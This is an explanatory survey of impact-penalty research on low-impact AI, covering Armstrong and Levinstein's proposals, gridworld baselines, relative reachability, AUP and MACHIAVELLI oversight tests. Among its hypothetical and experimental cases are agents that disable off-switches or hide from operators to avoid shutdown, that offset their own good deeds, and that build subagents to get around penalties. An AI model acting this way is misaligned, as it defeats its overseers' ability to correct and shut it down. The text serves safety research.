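The AI does nothing when μ is above 2 and takes over when μ is below 2. No value of μ makes modest help the best choice, because modest help has more impact per point of task score than taking over does. If modest help had an R of 0.1, it would be the best choice for any μ between 1.25 and 5.

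Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that the designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the AI might foresee long-term effects of its actions that the designers can't.

### Chaotic effects

A small change in the air can alter the weather weeks later, so switching on an AI will eventually change the paths of hurricanes. If the penalty counted every such change, all actions would receive about the same enormous penalty, and it would no longer influence which one the AI chose.

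Armstrong proposes estimating the two probabilities separately and then subtracting. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of ten coasts, and the AI knows that its actions will change which one but not how. It gives each coast a 10% chance in both worlds, so the difference is zero. Estimating the difference between the two actual outcomes would give a large number.

A commenter on the 2012 post objected with an example in which someone reads a boxed AI's answer and sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this, breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Another commenter replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that an AI that shifts a few electrons has no reason to think a hurricane has become more or less likely.

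The reply works only while the AI can't trace the effects of its actions. Lindner and colleagues argue that a more capable AI will foresee more of these effects, and so have a stronger incentive to do nothing. Using coarser variables doesn't fully solve this, because the weather may be one of those variables. The second measure has a similar weakness, since a detailed enough set of facts S could make an unpredictable effect predictable.

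Ignoring unpredictable effects also has a drawback. *Low impact* raises the question of whether releasing a poison would be acceptable if the AI didn't know who would be hurt. The AI might still foresee a rise in total deaths, but only if the variables included that total.

### Letting one message through

One repair is to exempt the AI's output. In the reference world, a backup system sends a random message, which has some tiny chance of being identical to the AI's message O. The penalty then compares worlds in which the same message went out:

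R = max over w of |P(V_w|X, O) − P(V_w|¬X, O)|.

This discourages the AI from affecting the world except through the message. But the message can contain anything, including something that persuades its readers to do harm.

The designers could restrict the message by putting a chatbot or a person in the box to answer if the AI doesn't start. A sensible answer would then no longer reveal that the AI was on. But the AI could match this reference perfectly by imitating the chatbot, and the designers would have gained nothing by building the AI.

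### Comparing only the successful worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest conditioning on success. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, or a random selector does if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the designers announce that the advice was good (announcement A). The penalty compares the world where the AI picked the winner with the world where the selector picked it by luck. The AI is free to make success much more likely, but the world where it succeeds should otherwise look like the one where the selector got lucky.

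The rarer the success, the weaker the protection. For any harmful event H,

P(H|¬X, A) ≤ P(H|¬X) / P(A|¬X).

If P(A|¬X) = 1/1,000, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance without the AI could have up to a one-in-1,000 chance in the lucky worlds, and the AI could match those worlds exactly. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 allows the same increase. The penalty also doesn't cover worlds where the advice fails.

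### Two AIs and an asteroid

Some tasks can't be done without a large impact, such as helping a laser deflect an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein divide this job between two AIs, Alice and Bob, who supply the laser's x- and y-coordinates respectively. The designers make Alice care only about worlds in which Bob is off. The laser will miss in those worlds anyway, so giving the correct x-coordinate has little impact there. Bob likewise cares only about worlds in which Alice is off, so giving the correct y-coordinate has little impact in those worlds. Because both AIs are actually on, the laser hits the asteroid.

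If Alice and Bob were robots that could see each other working, each would have to explain away what it saw, and nobody could predict what they would do. Alice could also, without penalty, build a machine that is harmless if Bob is off but starts a nuclear war if Bob is on. Armstrong's follow-up post, *high impact from low impact continued*, suggests requiring that even a superintelligent observer of Alice's output couldn't tell that Bob's status mattered to it.

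In a comment on Armstrong's post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy raises another problem. If the designers have a complete mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can ask an AI to solve the equations. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, its "correct" coordinate might affect the world in a way they didn't intend.

Two AIs can also cause harm that the penalty doesn't count. Suppose each would take over the whole job if the other failed. Each then calculates that the world would be much the same without it, so it counts its own impact as almost zero, however much they do together. Making each AI indifferent to whether the other exists would fix this case, but Armstrong and Levinstein concede that adding patches doesn't prove a design safe.

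### Can a measure of impact avoid human values?

The wiki entry describes Armstrong's proposals as "mostly shot down" but better than nothing. It suggests that a measure of impact could at least alert people to the largest effects of a plan before the AI carries it out. Lindner and colleagues similarly propose that the AI treat a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for advice. Used this way, the measure could flag a good effect by mistake without preventing it.

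A deeper difficulty is deciding which changes are large. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. This is a far larger change than the death of every human if we measure by the mass moved. Any sensible measure therefore has to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel still think impact may be easier to specify than value, because people with opposite values can agree that an event is important. They say Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland a major event.

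They also worry that an AI could change its own model of the world until its plans seemed to have little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly worried that the AI, which calculates R with its own probabilities, might modify the part of itself that produces them.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) keep the world without the AI as a reference but use it as a threshold instead of a target. An outcome is harmful only if people would value it less than that world, so an AI that cured cancer would no longer be penalized for its success. To measure how harmful an outcome is, they add a second reference, the value of a world that unfolds independently of human preferences, such as a randomly arranged one. If the world without the AI is worth 100 and the random one 0, a robot that breaks a vase might leave a world worth 99.99, while a catastrophe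 would leave one worth far less. They intend this definition for theoretical work, not as a goal for an AI. Calculating either value requires at least a probability distribution over what people want, which Armstrong and Levinstein had hoped to avoid specifying.

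## Inaction baselines in gridworlds: interference and offsetting

A *gridworld* is a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Because the designers know all its rules, they can calculate exactly what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) used gridworlds to show that a seemingly sensible penalty for changing the world can make an agent behave worse than no penalty would.

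They divide an impact penalty into two choices. The *baseline* is the state of the world that counts as no impact, and the *deviation measure* d gives the distance between the actual state and the baseline. At each step t, the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the reward for the task, s_t the state, a_t the action, s′_t the baseline state and β the weight of the penalty. The baseline has the same role here as the retrained model has in unlearning.

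### Three baselines

The simplest choice is the *starting-state baseline*, the world as it was when the agent began. In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for possibilities lost since the start has a reason to stop the person from eating. Preventing changes that the agent didn't cause is called *interference*.

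Krakovna and colleagues' *inaction baseline* is the world in which the agent is running but has done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen.

In the Vase environment, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The designers want the vase saved, so the agent gets 50 points for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline at every later step. Suppose the penalty is 2 points per step for 15 steps. An agent that rescues the vase and stops loses 30 of its 50 points. An agent that rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt to break keeps the reward and avoids most of the penalty, because the outcome matches the baseline almost perfectly. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

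*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it collects the reward. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

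But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Just after an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the vase on the belt, so the agent is never penalized for the breakage. An *inaction rollout* fixes this by simulating the agent doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state, then comparing the two futures. The vase breaks two steps later in the first future but stays whole in the second. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later steps, so that effects after a fixed cutoff still count.

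### Three measures of deviation

For the deviation measure, Krakovna and colleagues first define how easily an agent can get from state x to state y. If N is the number of steps this takes, the *reachability* of y is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where the discount γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, only the possibility of getting there matters, not the time it takes.

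The crudest measure is *unreachability*, 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), which depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. The Box environment shows its weakness. A box blocks the agent's way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it back. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement, because even on the longer one it ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one. For the same reason, an agent that has broken one vase would receive no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

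*Relative reachability* averages the loss over all the states S that the world could be in:

d_RR = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0), summed over every state s in S.

Suppose the world has 100 states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ = 1. If pushing the box right makes 10 of them unreachable and pushing it into the corner makes 60 unreachable, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6 before multiplying by β.

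Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set of *auxiliary* reward functions, which need not describe anything that anyone wants. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, the measure is

d_AU = (1/n) × Σ |V_i(s′_t) − V_i(s_t)|,

where n is the number of auxiliary functions and V_i(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued function i.

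Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure:

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | fail | pass | pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass only with γ = 1 | fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | pass | mostly fail | pass |
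| Inaction | Attainable utility | pass | fail or mixed | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | pass | pass | fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | pass | pass | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | pass | pass | pass |

An agent with no penalty did almost perfectly in Vase and avoided interference most of the time in Sushi, so the failures in those two columns come from the penalties. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes Sushi only because the agent can't get back to the start whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's behavior.

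One version of relative reachability with the inaction baseline did pass Vase. It used γ = 1 and counted only losses of reachability. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so this version does not penalize it, and the agent has nothing to offset.

The researchers chose β separately for each penalty and environment, using a performance score that the agent couldn't see. A failure in the table means none of the eight values of β they tried worked. A pass is a best case, since a designer who needs an impact penalty usually has no such score for choosing β.

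### Counting losses or counting all changes

Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts both gains and losses, but a designer can combine either rule with either measure. Suppose an agent could earn 4 and 6 points under two auxiliary functions in the baseline, and 7 and 3 after some action. The penalty is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 if only losses count, and (3 + 3)/2 = 3 if gains count too.

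The one-sided rule resembles a suppression target, although it still needs the baseline to define a loss. The two-sided rule is a matching target, so it also counts becoming more capable than the baseline as an error.

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming able to do more because people need to be able to correct the agent. Suppose a factory robot predicts that its operators will shut it down if it does nothing. A robot that is off can't achieve any goal, so hiding from the operators only raises what it can achieve. The one-sided penalty for hiding is therefore zero, while the two-sided penalty is large.

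Krakovna and colleagues found this pattern in a gridworld with an off-switch. With the inaction baseline, agents using one-sided versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents using two-sided versions left it alone. They add that the two-sided versions can also hinder an agent from making improvements that people want.

### AUP's five gridworlds

The full AUP reward for taking action a in state s is

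R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Q_i(s, ∅)],

where ∅ means doing nothing, λ is the weight of the penalty, and Q_i is the most reward the agent can expect under auxiliary function i after that action. The division turns the penalty into a share of everything the agent could achieve. If the values for doing nothing add up to 20 and an action lowers one of them from 8 to 3, the share is 5/20 = 0.25. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which brings all the values to zero and makes the share 1. With a task reward of 1, finishing is then worth 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

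Turner and colleagues also show how much a rollout can change the penalty. Suppose an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary function gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. The penalty for disabling the switch on the first step should therefore be 250, the difference between staying on and shutting down. Without a rollout, the penalty is only 1, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary function could do nothing for one step and disable the switch on the next.

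Attainable utility preservation (AUP) and several altered versions of it were tested in five gridworlds. Each gridworld had one behavior the agent had to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off-switch, putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
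|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

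Each change to AUP brought back the failure that the original design choice was meant to prevent. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and a two-sided rule. The two papers' results differ on one point: Krakovna and colleagues' agents with the starting-state baseline did leave the off-switch alone.

The auxiliary functions in these tests were random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough to protect the crate. Their explanation is that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others. For example, getting the crate stuck in a corner makes almost any goal that involves the crate harder to achieve.

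### From dozens of states to billions

Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is impractical outside tiny worlds, whereas AUP only has to learn values for its auxiliary functions. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states, based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent gets points for creating or removing certain cells, but it can ruin fragile green patterns just by walking past them.

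They used a single auxiliary function. The agent first explored at random while a network learned to compress what it saw into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% as many | higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% as many | about equal |
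| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% as many | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% as many | 111% as much |

The side-effect score is itself a distance from an inaction baseline. It compares the green cells at the end of a game with those the board would have had if it had evolved on its own.

Turner and colleagues also tried a penalty for every difference from the starting board. On the three tasks without random cells, this penalty often prevented more side effects than AUP, but the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

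AUP remained sensitive to its settings. Raising the weight from its default of 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary functions gave worse results than using one, which surprised the researchers. In the main comparison, they tested the agents on the same boards used for training, so those results don't show how AUP would do on new ones.

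### When doing nothing is dangerous

All these tests assume that doing nothing is a harmless default. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. With a stepwise baseline, the agent could then spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but each kind of task would then need its own default. Turner has suggested training a simpler policy to supply the default.

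The stepwise baseline also removes some offsetting that people want. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If the agent leaves the door open, strangers can get in. An inaction rollout predicts this, so the agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. One step later, the open door is the default, and the agent has no reason to close it.

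In another of her examples, a car has accelerated toward a crossing with a red light and a pedestrian. If the agent does nothing now, the car keeps going, so the agent is not penalized for hitting the pedestrian and would probably be penalized for braking. Armstrong commented that this makes the stepwise penalty inconsistent over time.

With the inaction baseline, both agents have a reason to undo what they started, because the door would have stayed closed and the car would never have moved. But the same baseline makes an agent put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna proposes leaving the task reward to distinguish these cases, by rewarding the vase being safe rather than the act of rescuing it. In the earlier example, the agent's penalty for the intact vase was 2 points per step. If the task gives more than 2 points for every step that the vase is intact, putting it back lowers the agent's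 score. A designer who can't change the reward could restart the baseline each time the agent earns a reward.

This gives the designer more work, because they must now describe the task well enough that the agent won't undo it. Krakovna considers that fair, since saying what an agent should do is much easier than listing everything it should not. Naiff and Goel think a short-term incentive to undo temporary effects is useful, but warn that reversing a change made long ago can do serious harm because other people have made decisions based on it.

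### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar penalty from the idea that side effects can matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterward. An agent that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. The paper therefore gives the agent a bonus for how well it could do a random future task, such as reaching a randomly chosen state.

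The bonus alone would cause interference, because an agent that takes the sushi keeps future tasks involving sushi possible. They therefore imagine a second agent that did nothing during the current task and then starts on the same future task. The bonus for task i is

V_i = E[γ^max(n, n′)],

where n is the number of steps that the real agent would need and n′ the number that the imaginary one would need. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the idle agent could put flowers in the vase in five steps. The bonus is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 if the real agent needs five steps or fewer, and zero if it has broken the vase. For a task involving sushi that the person would have eaten, n′ is infinite and the bonus is zero whatever the agent does. In worlds without randomness, this gives the agent the same incentives as one-sided relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

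The paper also gives a formal test for interference, which removes the task reward so that the agent receives only the bonus. An incentive to interfere exists if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy can earn more than the baseline in a world without randomness.

In the experiments, an exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects in the four environments small enough for it. A neural network that estimated the bonus was less reliable. In Sushi, it interfered 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 without the imaginary agent. In a puzzle with three boxes, it still caused about one side effect per episode, down from three with no bonus.

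Randomness remains a problem. Suppose a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in the 10% of cases where the vase would break, and should avoid breaking it in the other 90%. The agent can't work out which case it is in from an average over both. It would need to know what would have happened this time, with the same random outcomes. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to find this counterfactual in the real world.

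### Evading the penalty with a subagent

AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent itself could do. Turner notes in the comments on Krakovna's post that AUP would therefore miss a broken vase on the other side of the planet, which has no effect on the agent's prospects. He cares more about using AUP to stop an agent from gaining power.

Armstrong objects that an agent can gain power through a second machine. His simplest example, in *Appendix*, places a robot at one end of a long corridor and rewards it when any robot stands on a blue button at the other end. Special squares along the corridor permanently give a robot the power to teleport. The auxiliary function rewards reaching a red button that only a teleporting robot can get to, so the robot's attainable utility depends on its distance from the nearest special square. With a heavy penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor,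 always staying two moves from the nearest special square, as it was at the start, and never gains the power to teleport.

Now suppose the robot can build a second one from parts lying nearby. It can do this without changing its own distance from the special square, so it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing forever, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline. The second robot walks to the special square, gains the power to teleport and presses the blue button.

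Rollouts don't necessarily help. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a longer post from 2020, Armstrong programs the second robot to keep the first one's attainable utility unchanged as long as the first acts as the rollout assumes. Once the first robot does anything else, the second can act freely. The calculation shows no impact, even though the rollout never happens. This method is weaker when the rollout assumes inaction and the first robot stays inactive, because the second robot can't distinguish the rollout from what is actually happening.

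With the inaction baseline, a subagent helps a robot avoid the penalty for gaining abilities but not the penalty for losing them. A robot that gives its only pair of legs to an independent subagent is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button. But a subagent that ignores the robot's orders can go where the robot can't, and the robot isn't penalized for this because the subagent's abilities don't count as its own. Subagents therefore undermine the penalty on gaining power, and penalizing such gains was the main reason for making AUP two-sided.

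Adding the subagent's abilities to the calculation would require a definition of a subagent. Armstrong imagines the robot rolling a boulder past the red button instead. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, but a machine with a fixed program can't turn either. An agent may not even need a second machine, since it can jam its own steering and go straight past the red button without being able to press it.

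One commenter on *Appendix* called the problem the main open challenge in measuring impact, but thought a better definition of an agent's power might solve it. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to act for it. They point out that measures based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables, don't depend on who made a change, so building a subagent gives no special way around them.

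### A test with language models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP's penalty to agents based on language models. They replaced the auxiliary reward functions with five overseers, each a small language model that scores possible actions on one concern, such as harm or honesty. The penalty for an action is

Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is the baseline action.

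They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. The games offer no way to do nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. This avoids the problem with the car on the winding road, but the reference is now the safest option rather than what would have happened without the agent.

The method also sets the weight of the penalty automatically. After each action, it adds η × (ℓ − α) to λ, where ℓ is the number of avoidable violations, α the rate that the designer will tolerate and η the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.10, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean action lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady at one violation in ten actions. These are the averages over ten runs of one game:

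| Agent | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than the agent with no penalty and earned about the same reward. In a test with coding agents that were sometimes told to plant security flaws, the method also kept the rate of planted flaws near its targets, but the agents solved far fewer tasks than without oversight.

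Setting λ this way deals with a weakness of AUP, whose designers had to choose the weight by trial and error. But it works only if something reports each violation after the fact. In the game, another language model reported them using MACHIAVELLI's list of ethical violations, whereas Krakovna and Turner had hoped to avoid listing harms. The method also penalizes an action that the overseers consider much better than the baseline as much as one they consider equally far below it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after the harm has happened.
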